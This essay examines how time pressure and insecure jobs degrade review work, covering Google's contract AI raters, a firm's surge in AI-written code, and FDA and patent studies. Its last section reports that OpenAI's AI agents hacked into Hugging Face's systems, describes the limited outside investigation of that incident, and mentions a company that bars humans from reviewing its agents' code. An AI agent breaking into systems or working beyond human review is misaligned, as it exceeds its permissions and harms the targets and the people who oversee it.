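GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned engineering firm, supplies Google with people who rate, label and help train its AI products, including the Gemini assistant. It managed about 1,800 of them in February 2025, according to a union complaint described by Eidelson (2025) in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*. By May the number was about 1,400, according to Fraizer (2025) in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*. A union organiser told Fraizer that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

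Ricardo Levario joined GlobalLogic in 2023 after almost a decade in elementary schools. He was one of its first 25 "super raters", who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate and earn $20 an hour or more. Much of his work was grading and rewriting AI responses or drafting detailed instructions for training Google's products. Generalist raters start at $16 an hour, and those hired through staffing agencies earn about two-thirds as much as their co-workers.

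The most detailed account of the timer is in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, an advocacy group, released in September 2025. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. About 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of these said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. Every week, about a third frequently skipped tasks or passed them on for lack of time. A rater on Google projects said she checked facts all day, with five minutes for each task, while her employer closely monitored how long she took.

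On some projects, raters are not paid for time beyond the limit. A rater at Telus, another contractor, had five minutes to check that a YouTube video broke no rules, although the video could be three hours long. At normal speed, five minutes is less than 3% of a video that long. The rater said that anyone who took ten minutes would be paid for five. At the $14 an hour that Telus pays some raters, that is $7 for each hour worked.

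A former worker on the Outlier platform described a harsher rule, under which testers had two hours to make an AI model misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. A tester who makes a thorough attempt and finds the model robust therefore works for free. The rule also gives testers a reason to repeat a trick that usually works instead of looking for an unknown weakness.

Contracting firms also push raters to work faster so that they can win business. One rater recalled the person in charge of rating projects for Google telling staff, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job", because the firm had not yet secured the project. This is good evidence of pressure to shorten reviews, but the survey has no before-and-after times for a particular task, so we can't tell how much shorter reviews became. The pressure isn't new. Contractors at two other firms were already reviewing answers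 from Google's chatbot at breakneck speeds when it was still called Bard, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

The survey's percentages should be read with some caution. A union that was organising at GlobalLogic helped write the survey and found respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. The respondents worked for 28 contractors, not all of them on Google projects. The descriptions of the timer are more convincing than the percentages because workers at several firms described much the same system.

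### Rating answers outside one's expertise

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip a question if they lacked the expertise to judge the answer, for example in coding or mathematics. Google then told them not to skip prompts that need specialist knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't know, according to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024).

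According to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, raters could no longer skip an item unless the prompt or the response was missing, or the item contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One contractor objected in an internal message that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by passing the item to someone who knew more.

Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but in aggregate help measure how well its systems work. This is a fair defence of part of the change, because someone with no medical training can tell whether an answer about heart disease is readable or ignores the question. The note would also let Google give less weight to a rating from someone who did not know the subject, though Google did not say whether it does.

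Combining many ratings removes random mistakes, but it doesn't help when raters tend to make the same mistake. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about a heart drug, and the wrong answer is better written. If 30 know enough to choose the correct answer and the other 70 go by style, the wrong answer wins 70 to 30. Hiring more raters from the same pool would not change the result. The old rule would have let the 70 skip the question, and if they had, the correct answer would have won.

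Raters had few other ways to make up for missing knowledge. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that training was almost non-existent, although the company expected 97% accuracy. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic also expected 97% accuracy from content moderators while barring them from asking one another too many questions.

### What happened to raters who complained

On January 21, 2025, Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's internal social channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and working conditions. Two weeks later the company banned the use of those channels during working hours. In a recorded meeting, a manager told raters they could still chat about films and pets, but that money and days off were not appropriate to discuss with everyone.

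The next day Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 a.m. the following Monday, and by 1 p.m. Levario had been fired. He told Eidelson that the company said it fired him for breaching the new policy. The union then complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces workers' right to organise, alleging that the firing had made his colleagues less willing to exercise their rights.

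When Michael Bailey, another super rater, learned that his team's workload would increase, he said he wished the people the company had laid off were there to share it. At a later disciplinary meeting, a leader warned him about the effect of his efforts to "rally the troops". Bailey recorded the meeting with consent and shared the audio in a private chat for union members. GlobalLogic fired him after a leader got into the chat and saw the recording, Fraizer reports. The company also fired a woman who had warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their ability to join the union.

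These disputes were about pay, workload and organising. None of the three said that GlobalLogic had punished them for marking a Gemini answer wrong. But workload affects how long a reviewer can spend on each item, and a rater who has seen a colleague disciplined after complaining about it has good reason not to say that five minutes is too short. Levario's case also suggests that the escalation route was weak, since he complained to the parent company about its subsidiary and the subsidiary replied.

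Google said that the workers "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" (Google's parent company) and that Hitachi is responsible for their working conditions. It also said it audits suppliers against its code of conduct. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Hitachi employs the raters, but Google itself changed the rule about skipping questions, so Google controls at least some of the conditions that determine how good a review can be.

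More than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning in August 2025, according to Goreja (2025), who summarised a report in *Wired*. GlobalLogic employed more of them than any other company. Many workers linked the layoffs to their complaints about pay, job security and conditions, while some feared that they had trained AI systems to replace them. The timing does not show which explanation is right, and a contracting company may also cut staff because its client needs less work. But if an employer gives no reason for a layoff, the remaining staff may assume that complaints caused it.

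### A company that doubled its code output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a target of doubling their productivity within 12 months by using AI. The company would measure productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which another developer normally reviews before it is merged into the shared version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what followed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

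The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI. To remove the effect of anything that affected everyone, they subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. This comparison is fair only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Output was flat before people adopted AI, which supports that assumption, but the developers chose when to start and how much to use it.

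The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. With the strictest controls, the researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 across all developers, and the researchers cannot tell from the data how much of it was due to AI. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

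Across the company, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
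| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled, as one would expect of a team past its throughput limit. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the percentages understate the change. On these rounded figures, the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that nobody reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

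A developer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and had nothing to add. Half of all pull requests were approved this way before the mandate. The records don't show whether a reviewer read the change carefully or clicked "approve" to clear the queue. But nearly all of each reviewer's extra work consisted of approvals without comment, so some of it was likely cursory.

Pull requests that the company had labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments. But the researchers measured elapsed time, which includes waiting in a queue as well as reading, so nobody knows how many minutes of attention a typical change received.

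The company shortened its overall delays by sending fewer changes to people. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took about 63 hours or more before the surge, 114 at the peak and 73 in 2026, still longer than before the surge. Late in the study, the company also began letting some pull requests through with an AI review and automatic approval.

### What a revert rate detects

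Reverts, which undo changes that have already been merged, made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests at the end of the study than at the start. He and colleagues also checked whether developers who merged AI-written code had to repair it soon afterwards. In the following week or two, these developers opened more bug fixes than usual, but also about as many extra pull requests for new features, so they seem to have been busier overall. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say they cannot rule out slower damage.

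A change is reverted only if someone notices the fault, traces it to that change, and decides that undoing the change is easier than repairing it. A change that stops customers from logging in meets all three conditions within an hour. The revert rate is therefore a good measure of such faults, and its stability is evidence that the company was not shipping many more of them.

Security flaws often meet none of the conditions. Suppose a new billing page doesn't check who is requesting an invoice, so a customer can read another company's invoice by changing a number in the web address. The page works for everyone who uses it as intended, so nobody has a reason to revert the change until an attacker or a researcher tries another number, which might be two years later. By then other code depends on the page, so the team will probably write a fix instead of reverting the change, and the fault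 won't count toward the revert rate.

Design debt is even harder to see, because no single change is wrong. If an AI tool writes the same tax calculation in five places, all five copies may be correct. When the tax rule changes, a developer has to find and update all five, and may miss one. An attentive reviewer would have asked for a shared function at the start. Reviewers might make such a request in a written comment, but the share of changes at the company that received a written human comment fell by almost half.

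Growth also lowers the measured revert rate when faults take time to appear. The company's output rose by an average of roughly 9% a month, so each month had about 1.7 times as many pull requests as the month six months earlier. Suppose developers eventually revert 2% of all changes, always after six months. This month's reverts would then come from the smaller number of changes made six months ago, but the company divides them by this month's larger total, so the measured rate would be 1.2%. The distortion is negligible for faults that people find within a day and grows with the delay.

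The study's findings on bug fixes are less reassuring. The researchers estimate that, at the usage level of April 2026, AI multiplied bug fixes per developer by 2.6 and pull requests of all kinds by 1.8. They had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. The increase may be good news if developers finally had time for a backlog. But if the faults were new, the company was repairing them with further changes instead of reverts, so its revert rate would have stayed flat despite them.

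Other research on the quality of AI-assisted code is mixed. In an earlier study of open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor, He and colleagues found that a short-term gain in speed came with a lasting increase in complexity. But they also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who later extended code written with AI found it no harder to maintain. Neither result shows how much hurried reviewers miss.

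Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described challenges from AI-assisted authoring that can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review. They used AI review tools to draft comments or decide where to look first, and said the tools helped with quality and speed. Yet in the survey, developers who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up. The teams with the longest queues may be the most likely to adopt the tools, so this result doesn't prove that the tools are useless, but it does count against assuming that automated review will save reviewers time. Some companies have stopped trying to keep people involved in review. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its AI agents that humans must not review the code.

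### What differs between the two workplaces

The software company could let people read less code because programs can check a good deal of it. A program can test every change, and a change that breaks something basic tends to fail at once. The company used bots for deployment, test coverage and policy as well as for AI review, though He and colleagues did not measure how many faults the bots caught. No program can reliably check an answer about a rare disease in the same way, so Google needs the rater.

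Developers are also more likely to find out about their mistakes. About 45% of merged pull requests were followed within a week by a bug fix from the same author in the same part of the company's code. The author usually learns about a fault first, but a reviewer who works on the same product has a good chance of hearing about it too. Over time, both can learn which kinds of change are safe to skim. Raters have much less opportunity to learn. Some told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they never found out why the company had rejected their work, and only 14% of those surveyed said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear.

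Google's rule on skipping also gave raters less freedom to refuse an item. A rater who doesn't understand an answer or runs out of time still has to submit a rating, and nobody can tell a rushed rating from a considered one. The note about missing expertise helps when a rater doesn't understand the answer, but not when they run out of time. At the software company, about a third of pull requests went through without human review by the end, but the log shows which ones.

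Job security is the most obvious difference, but the evidence covers only the raters. GlobalLogic's raters had seen hundreds of colleagues laid off, and Levario spent his first year classified as temporary. The study of the software company does not report on dismissals there, or on what happened to a reviewer who held up a popular change, so it cannot show that secure jobs protected the quality of review. Developers elsewhere do face threats to their jobs. The study notes that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

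The evidence also doesn't show that speed damaged the raters' work but left the code unharmed. The evidence about raters is mostly testimony, and there is no public measure of how often their ratings are wrong. For the code, there are precise counts, but of things only loosely related to quality. Planting known faults in the material under review would give better evidence about both. According to one rater, Telus already grades its raters every week on quality-control tasks. The software company could do something similar with a sample of pull requests and compare its human reviewers with its AI tools.

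He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Managers would then be responsible for the code that nobody reads, instead of leaving that choice to whichever reviewer has run out of time.

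## Drug reviewers and patent examiners: measured effects of less time

Two US government agencies have better records of what hurried reviewers miss than the raters' employers or the software company do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell, and the Patent Office decides which inventions get a patent. Both have changed how much time their expert reviewers have, and later events suggest whether a decision was right. For example, a drug may turn out to injure people, or Europe's patent office may reject an invention that the American one accepted.

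Researchers have used these changes as natural experiments, in which a rule or event, rather than a scientist, gives some cases more time than others. Naito cites the patent research to support the condition V × L ≤ C.

### Deadlines in exchange for fees

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no deadline for deciding on a new drug. Critics complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about which ones it rejected. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between Congress, the FDA and groups that wanted quicker approvals. Drug companies would pay fees, and the FDA would spend the money on staff and in return review nine out of ten applications by a set date.

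The FDA's review period starts when the company submits its application. The agency has six months to review a "priority" drug, which treats a condition with no satisfactory therapy or significantly improves on existing therapies. For other drugs, it had 12 months at first and ten after 1997.

No law requires the FDA to meet these dates, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it fell short, according to Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. A late decision doesn't count toward the target, whether it is a week or a year late, so reviewers have a strong reason to finish by the end of month ten but much less reason to hurry after that.

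Carpenter and colleagues looked for this pattern in the dates of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in month six as in month four. By month eight it had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. Before the law, the chance in month six had been lower than in either month four or month eight. For standard drugs, the chance peaked in month 12 when the deadline was 12 months, and in month ten after the deadline changed to ten. This is hard to explain except as an effect of the deadline.

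### Safety problems after last-minute approvals

A change in approval timing does not necessarily cause harm. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, was the first paper to link such a change to safety. It reported that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. FDA officials challenged the finding the same year. Carpenter and three new co-authors reexamined the question in the 2012 paper, using data from more years.

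The later paper follows 337 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. It compares those approved in the last two months before their deadline with the rest, and reports the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

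| What happened to the drug later | Odds ratio, last two months against other times | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| New black-box warning, the kind reserved for serious dangers | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| At least one dosage form discontinued | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

If the FDA withdrew 3% of the drugs it approved at other times, an odds ratio of 6.92 would imply that it withdrew about 18% of the last-minute ones, which is about six times the rate, not seven. The last-minute drugs also drew roughly 70% more safety alerts. The result for discontinued dosage forms could easily be due to chance, and companies often drop a dosage form for commercial reasons anyway.

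The ranges, which follow from the published standard errors, are very wide. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the estimate rests on a small number of drugs and could change considerably if a few were reclassified. The data support the view that last-minute approvals carried more risk, but they are too imprecise to establish whether the odds were two or twenty times as high.

The likely cause is that reviewers rush the work they leave until the end. The FDA writes a drug's label late in the review, and the label tells doctors which patients should not take the drug and what to watch for. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors described a rush to finalise labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers. Carpenter and colleagues found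 signs that last-minute approvals skipped this step more often than other approvals under the same law, but the result was significant in only one of their two statistical models. If this explanation is right, reviewers made sound decisions about whether to approve a drug but had too little time to decide how doctors should use it.

### The regulator's objections and the harder-cases problem

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli make the sharpest criticism in *Time Enough for Safety*. They say that the 2012 analysis omits obvious confounding variables (other factors that could produce the same pattern) and that its data contain several clear errors. When they corrected the data and added the variables, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also co-written the 2008 challenge, so the criticism is part of a long-running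 dispute between two teams, not a neutral review. The criticism may still be right, because with so few withdrawals, errors in the data could well account for a large part of the effect.

One possible confounder is difficulty. Reviewers may approve easy drugs early and spend the whole period on risky ones, in which case the last-minute drugs would have caused more harm even with unlimited time. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, how many drugs already treated the same condition and how many the company had brought to market before. They also compared last-minute drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved after a similar length of review before the 1992 law, when hard cases also took a long time, and the result held. The makeup of the "other times" group also counts against this explanation, because it includes drugs approved after the deadline,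 presumably including some of the hardest cases.

Comparing the years before and after the law would be a weaker test. When Karen Lasser and Sidney Wolfe linked quicker approval to more warnings and withdrawals, they faced the objection that the agency was simply responding to harm faster. Koenig reports in FDAnews that Wolfe dismissed this possibility. The two Carpenter papers largely avoid the problem by comparing drugs approved under the same law.

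### The December surge

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied hurried reviews without relying on the legal deadlines. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators issue 18.6% of their drug approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rise at the end of each month, in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and in the week before the Lunar New Year in Asian countries. US approvals don't rise before the Lunar New Year, nor do approvals in Asian countries rise before Thanksgiving.

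No formal target explains these surges. The FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September, and official review periods differ from country to country. Cohen and colleagues conclude that reviewers are finishing pending work before a natural break. In the American and European data, drugs approved in the surges later had significantly more reported adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths in the more detailed American records. The effect was larger for Decembers when the regulator approved many drugs at once after approving relatively few earlier in the year.

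There is little evidence that December's drugs were harder cases. They were no more chemically or functionally novel than others, and they had not been under review for longer. Companies could have aimed for a lenient December review by applying ten months earlier, but applications did not surge in February. It's also hard to see why dangerous drugs would come up for decision before Thanksgiving in Washington and before the Lunar New Year in Asia.

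The main weakness is the use of side-effect reports to measure harm. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report side effects haphazardly, and a popular drug collects more reports because more people take it. In further tests on American data, Cohen and colleagues adjusted for how widely people used each drug. Their work supports the general claim that hurried drug reviews are worse, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the size of the effect under the 1992 law.

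### What patients gain from faster review

The average drug review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News. Someone with a fatal illness may live long enough to get a drug if it arrives 14 months sooner. Slow approval also leads to deaths, but these don't appear in adverse-event reports. The Mercatus Center, a policy institute, adds that a strict or slow regulator reduces the number of drugs that companies try to develop.

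Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed approvals cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They stress that they can't observe the benefits to patients who got the drugs, and that hurried reviews may do good overall if regulators are normally too cautious. A drug that saves 1,200 people a year would save 1,400 more if it arrived 14 months sooner, which equals the low end of their annual estimate. So evidence of harm from approvals rushed to meet deadlines is not an argument for returning to the slower reviews of 1991.

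But most of the benefit of faster reviews doesn't depend on the rush. If the FDA's standards are too strict, it makes little sense to relax them only for drugs that happen to come up for a decision in December. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or putting some drugs from busy periods into a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval. The deadlines also came with more money, and the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, so some of the time saved probably came from having more reviewers rather than from hurrying each one.

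Carpenter and colleagues also accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. But they point out that some of the harm fell on the people who had campaigned for the deadlines. One AIDS activist later regretted that the push for access had led to the release of drugs with well-documented toxicities and without rigorous data on whether they worked.

### Promotion and the patent examiner's hours

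Patent examiners get a fixed number of hours for each application, and they get fewer hours when they are promoted. Researchers can therefore compare the same examiner's decisions with more time and with less. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman did this in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, published in a journal in 2017. The figures below come from the 2014 working paper.

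The examiner's main job is to search earlier patents and publications for evidence that the invention is not new or would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who can't set out a reason to reject it must grant the patent. On average, an examiner spends 19 hours on an application, including arguments with the applicant's lawyer.

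The time allowed for an application depends on the technology and the examiner's grade. For an application about artificial intelligence, a junior examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and a senior examiner at GS-14 gets 23.4. Each promotion in between cuts the hours by roughly 10 to 15%, because the Patent Office assumes that experienced examiners work faster.

Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million applications that about 9,000 examiners had decided by July 2012, and used freedom-of-information requests to learn when each examiner was promoted. Supervisors assign applications roughly at random within a technology, so senior examiners don't get systematically better inventions. The table gives the estimated change in an examiner's work between GS-7 and GS-14.

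| Measure | Average | Change from GS-7 to GS-14, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 67.6% | +19.0 |
| Share of cited earlier work that the examiner found | 54.5% | −4.0 |
| Obviousness as a share of rejections | 45.4% | −4.4 |
| Patents renewed after four years | 88.6% | −21.7 |
| Patents renewed after eight years | 71.6% | −41.7 |

Owners must pay to renew a patent, so a fall in renewals suggests that the extra patents were worth less. The drop in search effort is small by comparison, and the measure is crude because it covers only applications that succeeded. The fall in obviousness rejections is also modest, but it is revealing because these rejections take much longer than rejections for lack of novelty. An examiner can show that an invention lacks novelty with one earlier document that describes it, but showing that it is obvious requires piecing together several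 documents and arguing that a skilled person would have combined them.

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had a GS-7 examiner's hours, the office would grant 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

### Other things that change with promotion

People who rise to GS-14 may be more lenient by temperament than people who leave, but comparing each examiner with their own earlier work removes that difference. A more serious concern is that examiners change with experience, regardless of the hours they are given. When Frakes and Wasserman controlled for years of service, the rise in the grant rate fell from 19 points to about 11. Among examiners who stayed on one grade, they found that the grant rate jumped on promotion to GS-14 and then drifted down, and by the ninth year it was about seven points below its initial level. Experience on its own seems to make examiners stricter,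 perhaps because they learn to build a case for rejection more quickly. If so, the grant rate rises on promotion despite their greater experience.

Reduced supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. The last two promotions let examiners sign off their own work, first partly, then fully, so they might grant more patents because their work is checked less. The same pattern appears at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision, but Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may informally relax their checks then too. Their best reply is that an examiner who was slacking would have no particular reason to cut back on obviousness rejections. Rejections of inventions as useless or not the kind of thing one can patent, which need no search of earlier work, did not fall at all.

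Renewal rates leave another problem, because they measure whether a patent is worth money, not whether it is valid. Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, addressed both problems by studying drug patents. Drug companies nearly always apply in Europe too, where the legal standard is similar and examiners have considerably more time. If European examiners reject an invention that US examiners accepted, the US patent is more likely to be invalid.

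In the year after an examiner's promotion, the share of their "secondary" drug patents that the European patent office also allowed fell by 9.7 percentage points, from an average of 86%. Secondary patents cover features such as the dose or a slow-release capsule, and judging whether those features are obvious takes a wide search. For patents on a new active ingredient, which examiners can check with good tools for searching chemical structures, the fall was 2.3 points and could be due to chance. The fall after promotion was also larger when the American examiner could not have seen the European office's search results. If promotion simply made examiners careless, the fall should be similar for every kind of patent.

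The 2020 paper also uses a change unrelated to promotion. In February 2010 the Patent Office gave every examiner two extra hours per application, and the quality of secondary drug patents rose sharply. Something else could have happened at the same time, but it would have to have improved quality just as promotions reduced it. The patent evidence is much stronger than the evidence on drug deadlines because it covers more cases, follows individual examiners, and shows that quality falls with less time and rises with more. Its main limitation is that one pair of researchers did most of the studies.

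### What more time would cost

Wasserman and Frakes have proposed giving examiners more hours, particularly examiners in higher grades, according to The Hamilton Project (2023). Not all patent lawyers have agreed. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) quotes a critic who thought it irrational to expect perfection for $10,000 to $20,000. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued more generally in 2001 that because very few patents end up in court, it may be cheaper to examine all of them lightly and let judges look closely at the few that matter.

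Frakes and Wasserman calculate that if examiners had 50% more time for one year's applications for secondary drug patents, the savings on later lawsuits alone would exceed the extra cost of examination. Cheaper generic drugs would also reach the market sooner, by a total of 16.9 years across all the drugs affected. Companies that expect shorter monopolies may develop fewer new medicines, a drawback the calculation leaves open.

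The Patent Office faces financial pressure as well as time pressure. Wasserman testified to the Senate that it collects issuance and renewal fees only on patents it grants, and that it grants more when it is short of money. The FDA's fees put pressure on it to meet deadlines, but they don't pay it more for approving a drug.

### How far this applies to AI reviewers

Too little time probably biases AI reviews toward approval, as it does patent reviews. Patent examiners who run out of time grant the patent because the law requires it. AI releases usually have a similar but unwritten presumption that the model ships on the planned date unless a tester makes a case against it. A tester with half the time will find fewer reasons to object, and the launch will look safer, even if everyone involved is honest and competent.

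Less time may also harm the same kind of work in AI testing as in patent examination. Examiners kept making the quick rejections but made fewer of the slow ones. For an AI tester, the quick work is running an established set of automated tests, and the slow work is building better tools around the model or following up an odd result that doesn't fit any category. METR's complaint about o3 concerned this slow work. A manager who checks whether testers have completed the standard tests would not notice that the slow work was missing.

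The size of the effect does not carry over to AI testing. An examiner's hours per application fall by about half over seven grades, while the testing time for OpenAI's models shrank by much more between GPT-4 and o3, well outside the range that Frakes and Wasserman measured. Reading documents about an invention is also a different task from provoking a model into misbehaving, so detection might fall faster or slower as time is cut.

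Drug reviewers and patent examiners are civil servants, who have traditionally been harder to dismiss than contract raters or start-up employees. None of these studies measured how secure they felt in their jobs, but their work got worse when they had less time, despite whatever security they had. This suggests that protecting AI testers from dismissal would not make up for a short review window. AI testers who are short of time and also afraid of losing their jobs may well do worse than the examiners did, but these data are not enough to estimate how much worse.

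The FDA also has a legal power that AI evaluators lack, because a company can't sell a new drug until the agency approves it. In the first half of 2022 the FDA approved 19 novel drugs and sent 14 letters declining to approve an application as it stood, according to Pink Sheet's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal*. The article also reports that the agency had begun to miss its target dates again after more than a decade of meeting nearly all of them. A drug can't go on sale while a late FDA review continues, but an outside evaluator that misses an AI model's launch date has usually missed its chance to influence the release.

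Even the FDA's deadlines protect reviewers' time better than a fixed launch date does. The FDA's review period starts when the application arrives, so a company that finishes its trials three months late gets its answer three months late, and the reviewers still have their ten months. When an AI developer finishes a model late and keeps the launch date, the whole delay comes out of the testers' time. A developer could do what the FDA does, without any new law, by fixing the length of the review and letting the launch date move.

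AI developers could also make the effect of deadlines on their own reviewers measurable. The drug studies needed little more than the date of each decision and a list of what went wrong afterwards. If developers published how many days each tester had with each model and the serious faults found after release, researchers could look for the same pattern. The record for each model would be shorter, because companies replace models within months, while a dangerous drug may stay on the market for years before anyone notices.

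## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026

AI companies can dismiss their reviewers much more easily than a government agency can dismiss a patent examiner. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation of a serious security incident. The researchers say the company punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Neither side has published enough to settle the question, but the dispute has exposed a conflict between keeping a company's secrets and letting outsiders review its work.

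### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR to investigate the agents' behaviour, and the two agreed terms on July 29. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR analysed the records using roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

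The original plan was a single two-day visit. METR then raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited the team back twice in August. On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196, some of which the team had already seen. If the investigation had ended on schedule, METR would have based its conclusions on less than a quarter of the transcripts it eventually read.

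Even the larger set had gaps, though METR believes it covered the vast majority of the relevant activity. The team could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself. It also couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the incident.

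OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. The agreement left out whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. METR has asked for much more in future cases, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

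METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This kind of statement is useful because an evaluator that cannot publish a fact can still tell readers that something important is missing.

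METR acknowledges in a footnote that it was aware its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It says this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Evaluators rarely confirm such pressure in writing, and METR did so about an investigation it thought had gone well.

METR and Redwood published their 91-page analysis on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On September 12, OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. It dismissed the three researchers less than three weeks later.

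### The researchers' account

The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on October 1. A week later the three researchers published a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety Advisory Group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their work and dispute the reasons for their dismissal. Each also posted on X a short account of what OpenAI had told them.

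| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports being given |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Studied whether people can monitor models by reading their reasoning; METR's technical contact for the investigation | The way he communicated with METR |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-led the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Accessing an executive's email |
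| Mikita Balesni | Tested models for bad aims and studied how to keep them monitorable; took part in the Hugging Face investigation | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations |

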